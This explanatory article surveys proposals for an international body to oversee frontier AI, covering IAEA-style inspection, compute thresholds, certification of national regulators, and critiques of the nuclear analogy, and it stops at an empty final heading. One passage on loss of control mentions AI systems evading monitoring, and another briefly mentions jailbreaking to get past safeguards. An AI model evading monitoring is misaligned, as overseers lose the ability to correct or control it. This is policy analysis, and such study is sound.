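# Proposals for an international body to oversee advanced AI

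## What would an international AI body do?

An international AI agency would be a permanent organisation of states, with its own staff and some power to set, check or enforce rules on artificial intelligence (AI). Scholars had proposed versions of the idea for about a decade before politicians took it up in 2023. That spring Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, three founders of OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, called for an AI counterpart to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which promotes civil nuclear energy and inspects nuclear material. The UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, soon backed them, as the Carnegie Endowment's *Envisioning a Global Regime Complex to Govern Artificial Intelligence* (2024) recounts. The many designs that followed range from bodies that would do little more than publish reports to at least one whose director could immediately tighten the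 legal limits on AI training.

### Frontier AI, compute and superintelligence

Most of the proposals concern frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. A general-purpose model can do many kinds of work, such as writing computer code, answering chemistry questions and operating a web browser. Because newer models keep surpassing older ones, *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) defines frontier AI by what models can do and sets no fixed threshold for their size or the computing power behind them. That definition will not go out of date, but officials would find it hard to use when deciding whether a rule covers a particular model.

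Compute, the processing power that trains and runs AI, is easier to count. It comes from specialised chips, usually in large data centres. The usual measure of a training run is its total number of floating-point operations (FLOP), each a single arithmetic step such as a multiplication. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) puts the cost of developing a leading system from scratch at hundreds of millions of dollars. Few organisations can pay that, and the chips they buy are physical objects that somebody can find and count.

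*International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) cites estimates that the compute cost of reaching any fixed level of performance drops about tenfold every two years. At that rate, matching the performance of a training run that costs $100 million today would cost $1 million in four years. Part of the drop comes from better algorithms, which need fewer operations for the same result. A legal limit on training FLOP would therefore allow more capable models each year unless somebody kept lowering it.

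Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all intellectual tasks. Since September 2026 the US administration has used "Super Intelligence" as a name for all AI, but the proposals for an international body use the word in its older, narrower sense.

### Why the risks cross borders

Misuse is the simplest case. A model that helps someone find software flaws or plan how to make a pathogen can be in one country, its user in a second and the victims in a third. Bengio and colleagues report that several companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 because their tests could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons. Some companies publish their models' weights, the learned numbers that make a model work, after which nobody can recall the model. Ho and colleagues conclude that national regulation may fail to manage the risks even inside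 the country that adopts it.

The statistics for this claim are weaker than the reasoning. *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2025), from the Beijing-based World Internet Conference, cites the EU's cybersecurity agency, which recorded 11,079 incidents in the year to June 2024. Only 322 of them, about 3%, affected more than one EU member state, and the count includes cyberattacks whether or not the attackers used AI. The case for international rules rests on the harm a few very bad incidents could do, and a count of ordinary incidents is little guide to that harm.

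A second danger is loss of control, in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control, with no clear way to regain it. Bengio and colleagues, whose evidence ends in December 2025, judged that systems at that time lacked the capabilities for this but were improving in relevant areas. By November 2026, *A Behavioural Framework for Predicting and Understanding Loss of Control* (2026) could cite a growing number of observations that may be precursors. It divides the risk into three parts: a motive at odds with what people intend, the capability to do harm, and the evasion of monitoring. It also criticizes most existing tests for examining one kind of failure in isolation. If such a system escaped control, national borders would not contain it, and the states it harmed might have had no say in how its developers built it.

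If the first to build advanced AI wins a large prize, each developer has a reason to spend less time on safety than it would if it were alone. This is usually called a race to the bottom. In an economic model by Fudenberg and Koh (2026), which *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) summarises, two firms choose how fast to advance while both face the same risk of disaster. Perpetual racing can be sustained when that risk is low but not when it is high. A slower pace is harder to sustain when the firms can hide what their systems can do. This last result is a reason to want inspectors, although the model describes two hypothetical firms, not real states.

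A government can stop a race to the bottom within its own country by binding every competitor to the same rule, but nobody has that authority across countries. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) makes this point about the United States and China in particular. It also cites a 2020 count of 72 research programmes in 37 countries that aimed at artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that matches people across most tasks. Very few of those programmes could afford a frontier training run today, but more will if costs keep falling.

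### Six jobs

The proposals for an AI body draw on six kinds of work that international organisations already do in other fields.

The mildest role is building scientific consensus. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) gathers experts to assess what the published science supports, but it does no research and doesn't tell governments what to do. One recent assessment had 234 authors from 66 countries and drew on 14,000 papers. A stronger role is setting standards, as the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) does for air travel. A body can also carry out inspections, as the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) does for nuclear material.

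Enforcing means penalising breaches of the rules. The World Trade Organization can authorise a wronged member to impose trade sanctions on the member that broke the rules, but even it does not impose the penalty itself.

The remaining two jobs, joint research and benefit sharing, involve producing things more than restraining anyone. States do joint research at CERN, the European particle physics laboratory. They share benefits through Gavi, a public-private partnership that funds vaccine innovation and negotiates bulk contracts with manufacturers on behalf of low-income countries. Supporters of AI bodies often want benefit sharing included because many countries have no prospect of building frontier AI and little reason to sign a treaty that only restricts them.

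### The four models of Ho and colleagues

Ho and colleagues were the first to arrange such jobs into a scheme that later writers adopted. Their July 2023 paper had eleven authors, including three researchers at Google DeepMind, one at OpenAI, and Yoshua Bengio, the computer scientist who later chaired the *International AI Safety Report*. The paper lists eight functions and groups them into four model institutions, each of which could be a new organisation or an addition to an existing one.

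| Model institution | Jobs it would do | Precedents |
|---|---|---|
| Commission on Frontier AI | Build scientific consensus on opportunities and risks | IPCC |
| Advanced AI Governance Organization | Set standards and help states apply them; possibly inspect, and control inputs such as chips | ICAO, IAEA, Financial Action Task Force |
| Frontier AI Collaborative | Share access to advanced AI; possibly develop it | Gavi, the IAEA's nuclear fuel bank |
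| AI Safety Project | Joint research on making AI safe | CERN, the ITER fusion project |

The authors describe what could go wrong with each. Unlike the IPCC, a Commission would have no mature science to summarise. If governments nominated its experts, as they do for the IPCC, this would make political pressure harder to resist. The authors still think a Commission would be worthwhile in most circumstances, but suspect that a smaller, less official panel might keep up with the field better.

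The Governance Organization could check compliance in more or less intrusive ways. States might report on themselves, as they do under the Paris climate agreement. The organisation might instead review whether each country's laws and regulators meet the standard, as the Financial Action Task Force does for money laundering. The most intrusive option would be to detect and inspect large data centres. The more intrusive the method, the harder it is to get states to agree to it. Setting standards is also slow, and AI is already widely used, so somebody would have to decide which models need international oversight and keep revising that decision.

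One purpose of the Collaborative would be to give a broad coalition protective AI, for instance to find and repair weaknesses in power grids. This is close to a contradiction, because a system good enough at that is also good at attacking power grids, and every additional member is another place from which it could leak. The Safety Project would need deep access to companies' models, which are their most valuable secrets, and it might draw safety researchers away from the laboratories building the dangerous systems. Ho and colleagues partly address the access problem. They argue that outsiders can develop many tests through an ordinary user connection, and that research into a model's inner workings, which does need the weights, may not need the newest model.

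One of the scheme's two groups of functions is headed "International Rulemaking and Enforcement", but none of the functions listed is a penalty. Members would have to apply pressure themselves. They might refuse to import AI from countries without certification, or withhold chips and access to the Collaborative's technology.

Ho and colleagues also judge which functions help with which problem. For rivalry between states, only monitoring compliance and controlling inputs get a plain "yes". Developing and sharing frontier AI get a "maybe", and scientific consensus, safety research and standards get a "no". On this account, the work that states would find easiest to accept does nothing directly about that rivalry. That seems right, though a shared view of the danger could make states readier to accept inspection later, and the paper describes consensus as a possible first step.

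In *Global AI Governance and the United Nations*, technology policy analyst Ryan Nabil objects that the four models take little account of how much arms control, human rights and trade differ. Nabil thinks the scheme is more useful within one such field than across all of them.

### The wider count of proposals

Later in 2023, Matthijs Maas and José Jaime Villalobos reviewed the literature in *International AI Institutions*, written for what is now the Institute for Law & AI. They counted 49 proposals for new AI institutions and sorted them under seven models. Five closely match the jobs above, with inspection and enforcement combined in one model. The review also separates political consensus, where governments agree on what to do, from scientific consensus, where experts agree on what is true. It adds emergency response, which Ho and colleagues do not list separately. The nuclear precedent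 for that job is a 1986 convention, adopted after the Chernobyl accident, that requires states to give early notice of a nuclear accident.

Founding a new institution on an existing model is only one of five approaches that Maas and Villalobos identify. States can also regulate at home in ways that affect other countries, as the US does with export controls on chips, apply existing international law, adapt existing organisations, or create a kind of institution with no precedent. Maas and Villalobos warn that people who propose models from decades ago often underestimate how reluctant states have since become to create new organisations. Their review is mainly a catalogue. They did not always assess whether a model would work, and they leave that to further research. It nevertheless became the standard survey of the subject. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) refers readers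 to it for the literature on new institutions, and the Future of Life Institute, a US campaign group, draws on it in *Global Governance of AI* for a list of seven "building blocks".

### Four things that people call a global AI agency

The review also shows that proposed bodies with similar names would do different things. Erdélyi and Goldsmith proposed an International AI Organisation that would host discussions and draft non-binding standards. Trager and colleagues used almost the same name for a body that would certify whether countries regulate AI properly, with trade barriers against those that fail. Marcus and Reuel's International Agency for AI would convene experts and develop tools. Guest's International Agency for Artificial Intelligence would send inspectors to sites and verify how chips are used.

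Suppose a company starts a training run larger than states have agreed is safe. If the agency is a forum, like the G20 group of large economies, governments can raise the matter at the next meeting and perhaps issue a statement. A standard-setter will have published the rule that the run breaks, but it relies on the company's own government to enforce it. An inspectorate can discover the run and report it to its members, who then decide how to respond. Only a regulator with legal force can order the company to stop.

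Aviation shows how much a standard-setter can achieve without that last power. ICAO calls interpreting and implementing its standards a "sovereign regulatory responsibility" of states. A state may depart from a standard if it notifies the organisation, and may also set a stricter one, according to SKYbrary's *International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO)*, an entry in an aviation safety reference. The standards carry weight because other countries can close their airspace to airlines from a state that falls short. One organisation can also play several of these parts. IFATCA's *How ICAO works*, a guide from the air traffic controllers' federation, lists ICAO as a global forum, a standard-setter and an auditor of compliance.

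A few proposals ask for a regulator. Chowdhury wanted a body that could make companies change a generative AI model or halt its use. The treaty text in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) would let a Director-General change the FLOP limits immediately if delay posed a security risk, though any member of the Executive Council could veto the change.

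These distinctions mostly disappeared in the politics of 2023. Nabil observes that Rishi Sunak, then the British prime minister, had in mind something like CERN while Altman wanted something like the IAEA, yet both counted as supporters of a global agency. OpenAI's founders were asking for more than the comparison with the IAEA suggested. Their authority would inspect systems, require audits, and be able to restrict how widely a company deployed a model. The IAEA cannot restrict the deployment of nuclear power stations, which national regulators license.

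## How would an agency modelled on the nuclear inspectorate work?

People who call for an "IAEA for AI" usually have in mind the IAEA's safeguards, the declarations, accounts and inspections that the agency uses to check that states do not divert nuclear material to weapons. Critics of the comparison, including Chatham House in *The nuclear governance model won’t work for AI* (2023), are arguing about the same procedure.

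### Nuclear safeguards, step by step

Safeguards start with an agreement between a state and the agency. The usual kind, which the IAEA calls comprehensive, covers all nuclear material in the state's peaceful activities, declared or not. Nuclear Engineering International's *Safeguards strengthened across 190 states in 2024* counts 182 comprehensive agreements among the 190 states. The five countries that the 1968 Non-Proliferation Treaty recognises as nuclear powers, including the US and China, have a lighter arrangement. Each gives the agency a list of eligible facilities, and the agency picks some of them to inspect.

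The state then sends the agency an itemised list of the nuclear material at each facility, giving its type, form, quantity and location. It also sends the facility's design, and for a new plant that duty begins once the state decides to build, according to the IAEA's *Safeguards Glossary* (2022). The agency keeps accounts from these declarations. Opening stock plus receipts, minus shipments, should equal the stock that inspectors find at the end of the period. Any difference is called "material unaccounted for". Plants that process powders and liquids usually show some difference because no measurement is exact, so the agency uses statistics to judge whether the difference is too big to be measurement error.

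Inspectors test the accounts on site by counting items, taking samples for analysis and checking the seals and surveillance equipment that would reveal tampering between visits. Possible anomalies include a broken seal, a refusal to let inspectors in, and a discrepancy of at least one "significant quantity", which is roughly the amount of material from which somebody might be able to make a bomb, allowing for losses in manufacture. The agency also estimates how quickly a state with everything else ready could turn the material into metal bomb parts.

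| Material | Significant quantity | Time to make bomb parts | Goal for detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plutonium separated from reactor fuel | 8 kg | 7–10 days from metal, 1–3 weeks from pure compounds | 1 month |
| Unused highly enriched uranium (at least 20% uranium-235, the isotope that bombs need) | 25 kg of uranium-235 | 7–10 days from metal, 1–3 weeks from pure compounds | 1 month |
| Either of these inside used reactor fuel | Same amounts | 1–3 months | 3 months |
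| Uranium with less than 20% uranium-235 | 75 kg of uranium-235 | 3–12 months | 1 year |

The detection goals come from the 2001 edition of the IAEA's glossary. They apply where the agency has not been able to rule out undeclared material, and it may relax them where it has. If the material is already metal, a state could make it into finished weapon parts in 7–10 days, but the agency aims to detect the diversion within a month. Its sampling plans aim for a 90% chance of detecting a diversion where it wants high confidence, and 20% where it accepts low confidence. An advisory group proposed the original figures in 1977 as provisional guidelines, not requirements, according to the Nonproliferation Policy Education Center's *Adequacy of IAEA's safeguards for achieving timely detection*. The agency relies on deterrence, since a state that runs a serious risk of early discovery may decide not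 to divert material.

For decades, inspectors concentrated on the sites that states had declared. After the 1991 Gulf War, investigators found secret nuclear sites in Iraq. The IAEA responded with a programme to check whether declarations were complete as well as correct, which led to an additional protocol in 1997 that gives it more information and access to more places. The IAEA concluded that all nuclear material was in peaceful use in 75 of the 137 states that had both a comprehensive agreement and the protocol in 2024. For another 61, it could conclude this only about the material they had declared.

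If the agency suspects a breach, the matter goes to its board of 35 states. The board can refer the state to the UN Security Council, which can impose sanctions or authorise military action, as *Governing dual-use technologies* (2024) explains. The agency itself cannot punish anyone. *Do We Want an “IAEA for AI”?* (Wasil, 2024) uses Iran as an example. Whistleblowers revealed a secret nuclear programme, inspectors found Iran in violation, the agency reported it to the Security Council, and sanctions followed. The sanctions led to negotiations and a deal that took effect in 2016, under which Iran cut back its programme and accepted extensive inspections. Inspectors supplied the evidence throughout, but the pressure on Iran came from other states and weakened when the US withdrew from the deal in 2018.

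### What OpenAI asked for in 2023 and 2026

In OpenAI's blog post *Governance of superintelligence* (2023), Altman, Brockman and Sutskever proposed that an AI project come under an international authority once it passed a set level of capability or of resources such as compute. The authority could inspect and audit systems, test them against safety standards, restrict their deployment and set the level of security around them. They thought that tracking compute and energy use could make this practical.

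Companies and open-source projects below the threshold would need no licences or audits. The founders judged the risks of existing systems comparable to those of other internet technologies, so the threshold would have exempted everything OpenAI was then selling. They wanted the authority to work on existential risk and leave other questions, such as what an AI may say, to each country. Companies could first adopt parts of the regime voluntarily, and individual countries could then make it law. The founders also suggested that the world might agree on a maximum yearly growth in frontier capability, backed by the new organisation. They did not explain how to measure such growth or what would happen to a company that refused an inspection.

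Altman renewed the call at the AI Impact Summit in New Delhi on 19 February 2026. He said the world "urgently" needed regulation and might need something like the IAEA, according to the AFP report in The Standard's *OpenAI's Altman says world urgently needs AI regulation*. Outlook India's *AI Impact Summit 2026* (2026) carries a longer version of the sentence, in which Altman wanted the body for international coordination, and especially for an ability to act rapidly. That request did not include the inspections, audits and limits on deployment that had defined the 2023 proposal. This may be only a change of emphasis, since a conference speech is a poor place to list an agency's powers.

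Two other changes, on centralisation and timing, are clearer. In 2023 the founders suggested that one way to coordinate was for major governments to set up a project that many existing efforts would join. In New Delhi Altman warned that centralising the technology in one company or country "could lead to ruin". In the 2023 post, the founders thought it conceivable that AI would exceed expert skill in most fields within ten years, whereas ANI's *India's leadership in Sovereign AI great to watch* (2026) quotes Altman as expecting early superintelligence in perhaps "a couple of years". In July 2026 he moved even further from an inspectorate, proposing in the *Financial Times* a "simple framework" built around a US-led forum of governments, independent technical experts and others.

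### Putting AI in place of uranium

*Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance* (Krawec, 2026) looks for an AI counterpart to each of 24 IAEA tools, without taking a side on whether the world needs such an agency for AI. If states wanted the stronger 2023 version, the itemised list of nuclear material would become a hardware inventory report, in which a developer or data centre operator lists every chip, server, memory unit, storage device and cooling system on a site. The AI agency would keep the report confidential, as the IAEA does with state declarations.

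Krawec rates this tool as hard to introduce because it needs a central body that can compel companies to report. Krawec gives voluntary reporting a medium rating. Companies already publish system cards, documents that describe a model's abilities and risks, and they could add incident reports and test results. The easiest tool to copy is the IAEA's database of open sources, which gathers news, scientific papers, trade announcements and social media posts twice a day for analysts to review. Independent researchers could build one for AI without permission. In the nuclear system, however, the database is a supplement, useful because analysts can compare outside information with what the state has declared and what inspectors have measured, both of which require an agency.

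A threshold in FLOP would replace the significant quantity. *International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) gives 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP as an example. The agency would have to keep lowering that figure as algorithms improve, whereas the amount of plutonium needed for a bomb hardly changes. A threshold based on capability would follow the danger more closely, but testers cannot measure what a model can do until it is at least partly trained, and by then somebody could already have stolen or misused it. Officials can apply a FLOP threshold earlier, to a planned training run.

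Detection time is harder to translate to AI. Trager and colleagues suggest licensing data centres with more than about 1,000 advanced chips. If each chip does 400 trillion useful operations a second, a realistic rate for 2023 hardware, 1,000 of them would reach 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP in about 29 days, and 10,000 would take less than three. An inspector who visited once a month, as the IAEA's strictest goal implies, could miss an entire training run. Brundage, in *Iran and the opportunities and limits of an “IAEA for AI”*, thinks some critical changes to an AI system might take hours, minutes or even seconds, though the most dangerous work might also take months. He suggests that AI auditors could help human inspectors keep up, but doubts that anyone yet knows which risks this would work for.

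The safety tests have no real equivalent in nuclear safeguards. A nuclear inspector checks whether material is where the state says it is, which can be measured in kilograms. An AI inspector applying OpenAI's list would have to decide whether a model is safe enough to release, and two competent inspectors could disagree. The agency would need expertise closer to a drug regulator's, along with constant access to the companies' models. How far chips and data centres could be checked by technical means is a separate problem, and even a perfect count of chips would not show whether a model is safe enough to release.

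### Chesterman's international AI agency

Simon Chesterman, a law professor at the National University of Singapore, has been developing plans for an International Artificial Intelligence Agency since at least 2021. He borrows both the IAEA's structure and the political bargain behind it. US President Dwight Eisenhower proposed the IAEA in his "Atoms for Peace" speech to spread the civil benefits of nuclear technology while discouraging military use. In Chesterman's version, set out in Cosmos' *Redlining the robots*, countries with advanced AI, such as the US and China, would agree to share some of it with the rest of the world. States would also set red lines, most obviously against weaponised AI and AI that nobody could contain. Chesterman does not expect industry self-restraint to be enough to uphold these limits, and argues that consistent enforcement needs global coordination.

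Such an agency could spread the technology it is meant to control, as could Ho and colleagues' Collaborative. Trager and colleagues note that some states are believed to have used the IAEA to learn technological secrets. An AI agency that shared finished services, such as a medical model running on the agency's own servers, would reveal less than one that shared model weights or training methods.

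By July 2026 Chesterman was arguing for something milder. He and Wendy Hall, a computer scientist at the University of Southampton, made their case in *We can’t wait for an AI crisis before taking action* (Chesterman and Hall, 2026), in the week when governments met in Geneva for the first UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance. Both had worked with the UN's advisory body on AI. They were partly answering Altman's "simple framework", which had left out the UN.

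Proponents give four reasons for an agency. AI advances faster than governments can legislate or hire regulators. National rules are diverging while the companies and the harms cross borders, and many countries will end up adopting rules they had no say in. Leading companies ask for trust while resisting outside scrutiny and liability. Without deliberate action, the countries that shape AI will move further ahead of the rest in computing power, data and skilled people.

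Their agency would maintain a shared evidence base and support common standards for safety tests, incident reports and monitoring. It would help governments strengthen their own regulators and provide a trusted place to exchange information about frontier risks. It could also give a permanent home to the existing network of national AI institutes, which already works on common methods of measurement. It would not license every model, and none of its listed functions includes the power to enter a data centre or refer an offender to another body. Under Ho and colleagues' four models, it is a scientific commission with a standard-setting arm. It is less like the IAEA than the name "agency" suggests.

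Chesterman and Hall would start with a coalition of willing states, scientific bodies, civil society groups and companies, without waiting for every country to agree. They name Britain, France, Germany, Switzerland, Singapore, India, Japan, South Korea and the Gulf states as candidates. They accept that the US and China will be indispensable in the long run but do not want either to delay the start. Robinson's 2025 plan, as *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) describes it, would instead have the US and China negotiate immediately, under a UN umbrella, to establish an initial agency by 2028.

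Which order is better depends on what the agency is for. Middle powers can build shared tests and train regulators without the superpowers, and delaying that would be a waste, but they cannot restrain a race between American and Chinese developers from outside it. Chesterman and Hall would reply that the main conflict is between governments and private companies, whichever country the companies are in. That fairly describes the problem most governments face, but Washington and Beijing still fear falling behind each other. In the same week, Rafael Grossi, the head of the IAEA, came out against global control of AI in an interview with the Russian news agency RIA Novosti, *Гросси выступил против глобального контроля над искусственным интеллектом* (2026).

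### Certifying countries instead of companies

Trager and colleagues propose that national regulators inspect companies and that an international body inspect the regulators. Their International AI Organization would agree minimum standards and certify each country that had put them into law and could enforce them. The approach combines ICAO's audits of national aviation authorities with the Financial Action Task Force's reviews of money-laundering controls. The Task Force reviews a country's laws, checks whether the country achieves 11 practical outcomes, and publishes "grey" and "black" lists of countries with weak controls.

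To earn a certificate, a country might have to require three kinds of licence. One would cover developing and releasing any model above the FLOP threshold, and the developer would have to submit its plans before training began. Another would cover companies that do large training runs, and would depend on their security and past conduct. The last would cover big data centres. Their operators would have to account for every advanced chip they bought, report customers who were training frontier models, and refuse to serve those without a licence. A small country without the staff to do all this could ask the international organisation to monitor its companies, while keeping the power to fine or prosecute them.

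Certified countries would penalise an uncertified country by refusing to import products whose supply chains included its AI, and could also refuse to export chips to it. These penalties are modelled on the airspace bans used to enforce ICAO's standards. The US aviation regulator runs its own checks on other countries' authorities, and China and the European Union have related rules, so a government has to meet the standards if it wants its airlines to reach the largest markets.

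To keep the penalty from lapsing, Trager and colleagues would also require a country to write the trade restrictions into its own law before it could be certified. International sanctions usually fail because each state hopes that others will bear the cost of imposing them. Under this proposal, exclusion would happen by default, and a government that wanted to spare an offender would have to make the political effort to change the rules. The arrangement is vulnerable because it depends on a few large markets, and if one of them left, others might follow.

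The design also protects secrets better than an IAEA for AI would. A national regulator would see a company's algorithms and training methods, while the international staff would mostly examine the regulator. Trager and colleagues call this separation a firewall. It is incomplete, because whoever sets a FLOP threshold needs to know how efficient the best algorithms have become, which a leading company would rather keep secret. They suggest copying how the IAEA handles material from national intelligence services, with non-disclosure agreements, a small circle of readers and private briefings for the director general. They expect this to reduce the problem but not solve it.

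Trager and colleagues offer two figures in support. Civil aviation accidents worldwide fell from 41 in 1944, when states founded ICAO, to 23 in 2019, although passenger numbers had grown many thousandfold. The share of countries complying with the Task Force's recommendations rose from 36% in 2012 to 76% in 2022. Neither figure isolates the effect of certification. Aircraft, engines and navigation also improved greatly over those 75 years. The second figure shows that governments will change their laws to satisfy an international assessor, but Trager and colleagues concede that nobody can easily tell whether less money is being laundered.

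Applying the penalty to AI would be harder than grounding an airline. Aircraft are registered and land at airports, but a customs officer inspecting software or a car could not easily tell whether its designers had used a model from an uncertified country, particularly if they had downloaded the weights for free. Trager and colleagues acknowledge that controls on software would have to develop further. The scheme also excludes AI that states build for their armed forces and intelligence services. Starting with civilian AI made sense in 2023 because private firms led the field. US companies had invested about $47 billion in AI the year before, compared with about $3 billion from the federal government. But rules for civilian projects would do little to reassure a state that fears its rival's military projects.

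*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) distinguishes an IAEA-style agency, which monitors projects, from Trager's organisation, which certifies jurisdictions. The choice matters most when the government itself is under suspicion. Certification works well when a state is willing to comply but its companies are careless. If the state wants to cheat, outsiders have to inspect because its own regulator can't be relied on to report violations.

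### The case for an agency

The argument for any of these bodies begins with the idea that common rules can stop the race to the bottom. If every country applies the same minimum standard, developers can be cautious without falling behind competitors. Even a modest rule works if it covers all the leading developers.

A rule works only if each side believes that the other is keeping it. Suppose two states each assign a value of 3 to mutual restraint, 2 to racing alone, 1 to racing when the rival also races, and 0 to holding back while the rival races. If a state puts the chance that its rival holds back at *p*, restraint is worth 3*p* and racing is worth 2*p* + (1 − *p*), or *p* + 1. Restraint is the better choice once *p* is above one half. Two states that both prefer a slower pace can therefore end up racing only because they distrust each other, and inspectors who raise each side's confidence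 in the other from 40% to 60% would change the outcome without punishing anyone.

The result changes if winning the race is worth more than mutual safety. If the value of racing ahead alone rises from 2 to 4, racing is worth 3*p* + 1, which is more than 3*p* however trustworthy the rival is. Inspection by itself then achieves little. States would need a penalty large enough to cancel the gain from winning, such as the loss of chips and markets that Trager and colleagues propose, and inspectors would be useful mainly for showing when to apply it. Much of the disagreement about an IAEA for AI is over which of these situations the US and China are in. States that took the risk of losing control of AI seriously would be closer to the one where mutual safety is worth more, since a victory that ends in disaster is worth very little.

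Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025), in *Verification for International AI Governance*, argue that states' ability to reach an agreement may depend on whether they can verify it. An outside inspector also helps an honest state, which otherwise has no convincing way to prove its restraint. Hans Blix, a former head of the IAEA, compared the agency's work to lift inspection. He remarked that if a sign named the building's owner as the inspector, "maybe there wouldn't be the same credibility".

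Supporters can also note that the IAEA began with fewer powers than it has now. Its first safeguards, in the late 1950s and early 1960s, covered only research reactors and small power reactors. States accepted more safeguards as they came to trust the inspectors and as failures such as Iraq exposed gaps. The agency now has 178 member countries. An AI agency could likewise begin with chip inventories and a few agreed tests. However, the IAEA took 40 years from its founding to reach the additional protocol, while the timescale Altman discussed in New Delhi was a couple of years.

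## Does the comparison with nuclear weapons hold?

An inspectorate copied from the IAEA can work only if AI shares the features of nuclear technology that inspectors rely on. In June 2023, weeks after OpenAI's founders published their proposal, Yasmin Afina and Patricia Lewis wrote for Chatham House that it does not. They argued that bomb-makers need particular materials that are hard to get and easy to detect, while AI is essentially software. Their opponents reply that the most advanced AI also depends on scarce equipment. Developers do need that equipment to train a model, but once trained, the model is essentially software.

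### Chips in place of uranium

Building a nuclear weapon requires plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which leave such distinctive traces that routine inspections can expose secret work. Afina and Lewis accept that training AI can take heavy investment and supercomputers, but they object that the finished product spreads through every part of society and that open-source AI makes it even harder to contain.

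An appendix to *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry and colleagues, 2024) sets out the opposite view, comparing compute to uranium and data centres to enrichment plants. Both need large capital investments and yield things with safe and harmful uses. Both also come in measurable grades, based on the level of enrichment for uranium and operations per watt for chips.

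One Taiwanese company, TSMC, dominates production of the most advanced chips, and it depends on machines from one Dutch company, ASML. Miles Brundage, who worked on the compute paper, thinks this makes computing much easier to monitor than nuclear technology, because there is only one TSMC and one ASML but nine nuclear powers. However, he is comparing suppliers with countries that already have the weapon. Still, an inspector tracing the chips would have very few factories to start from.

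Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn give the fullest answer to this argument in AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance*. They say that suppliers cannot reliably keep chips away from people who want them. They point to reports of large-scale smuggling of Nvidia's advanced chips into China, and think Chinese companies could eventually learn to make their own. Better algorithms also reduce the number of chips a developer needs. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) adds that chips, unlike nuclear material, are not radioactive, so radiation detectors at borders will not find them.

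These are good reasons to doubt that anyone could deny chips to a whole country. They are weaker objections to a plan to track the largest data centres. A smuggler can get chips past customs, but a frontier training run needs many thousands of them working together.

The comparison fails once a model has been trained. Every bomb needs its own plutonium or uranium, but anybody who has a trained model's weights can copy them at almost no cost and run them on far less hardware than the training took. Sastry and colleagues concede that released weights have no direct nuclear parallel and could undermine controls on hardware.

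Vadim Kozyulin, of the Russian foreign ministry's Diplomatic Academy, told the Russian news site Lenta in October 2026 that an AI counterpart to the IAEA was unlikely. He said a comprehensive ban would be "practically impossible" to check technically, because AI has a great many users, spreads quickly, often has both civil and military uses, and can be built into many kinds of system, while the most advanced work may be secret. He added that the US military knows how hard AI is to control. The number of users is a strong objection to a ban on using AI, but a weak one to a limit on training frontier models, which few organisations can afford. Secrecy is a problem for both a ban on use and a limit on training.

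The spread of weights matters less if only the newest models can do serious harm, because watching the few places that train them then covers most of the risk. But Horowitz and Kahn suspect that slightly older open models may be good enough for most businesses, criminals and core military functions. If they are right, states would have less reason to stockpile controlled chips, and inspectors who counted chips would learn less about what those states could do.

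### Civil and military use

Like AI, nuclear technology can't be cleanly divided into civil and military uses, because the same enrichment plants can make reactor fuel and bomb material. But inspectors can measure how far a state has moved towards a bomb. The 2015 nuclear deal limited Iran to enriching uranium to 3.67%, and a bomb needs about 90%. When Iran reached 60%, other governments could see how much closer it had come.

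AI has no such number. A model's FLOP count does not depend on its purpose, and a model that finds software flaws can help the defender or the attacker. People can also trick a civilian model into ignoring its safeguards, which is called "jailbreaking". Specialists at a February 2026 meeting, described in the Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Risks* (2026), thought this made AI open to misuse by a wider range of actors than nuclear material is.

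Restricting AI would also disrupt more civilian activity than restricting nuclear technology. Horowitz and Kahn note that nuclear power supplies less than 10% of the world's energy, and a country can do without its own enrichment plant. A strict limit on AI training would affect hospitals and software companies as well as armies. Horowitz and Kahn also argue that even a crude, old-fashioned bomb transforms a country's position in the world, whereas the value of AI rises gradually with its performance. Negotiators would therefore have to agree on what level of AI performance is too high, while a nuclear treaty can be based on whether a state has the bomb.

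Horowitz and Kahn allow that superintelligence might be an exception, because it could give its creator a lasting advantage. Possessing it would then matter as much as possessing nuclear weapons. They call the idea ambiguous and unproven. But some of the proposed agencies would exist solely to prevent superintelligence, so the exception covers what their supporters worry about most. The nuclear comparison fits a ban on superintelligence better than it fits the regulation of AI in general.

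### Agreement on the danger

When governments first discussed the control of atomic energy, atomic bombs had already destroyed two cities. Afina and Lewis wrote in 2023 that there was "no hard scientific evidence" of an existential risk from AI, and that fear of one drew attention away from documented harms to ethnic minorities and people in developing countries. Since then, AI companies' own tests have made the danger of biological misuse harder to dismiss.

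Experts still disagree about how large the danger is. More than 60 people from government, industry and research attended the February 2026 meeting. According to the Federation of American Scientists, they considered the risks of nuclear weapons certain and fairly well understood, and those of AI uncertain and changing. They also doubted that a body modelled on the IAEA would suit AI. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for stricter control of AI, paid for the event, so the doubts are unlikely to reflect its wishes.

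Agreement on the danger of nuclear weapons was slow to produce international controls. The Soviet Union rejected the Baruch Plan, the US proposal for international control, soon after Hiroshima. States founded the IAEA 12 years after the bombing and agreed the Non-Proliferation Treaty 23 years after it. Boudreaux and colleagues (2025), whose work Sophia Hatz discusses in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, argue that the treaty became possible only when the superpowers were vulnerable to each other and both gained from preventing others from getting the bomb. If that is right, a frightening AI accident would lead to a treaty only if Washington and Beijing also concluded that restraint served them better than trying to win.

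### Companies and leading states

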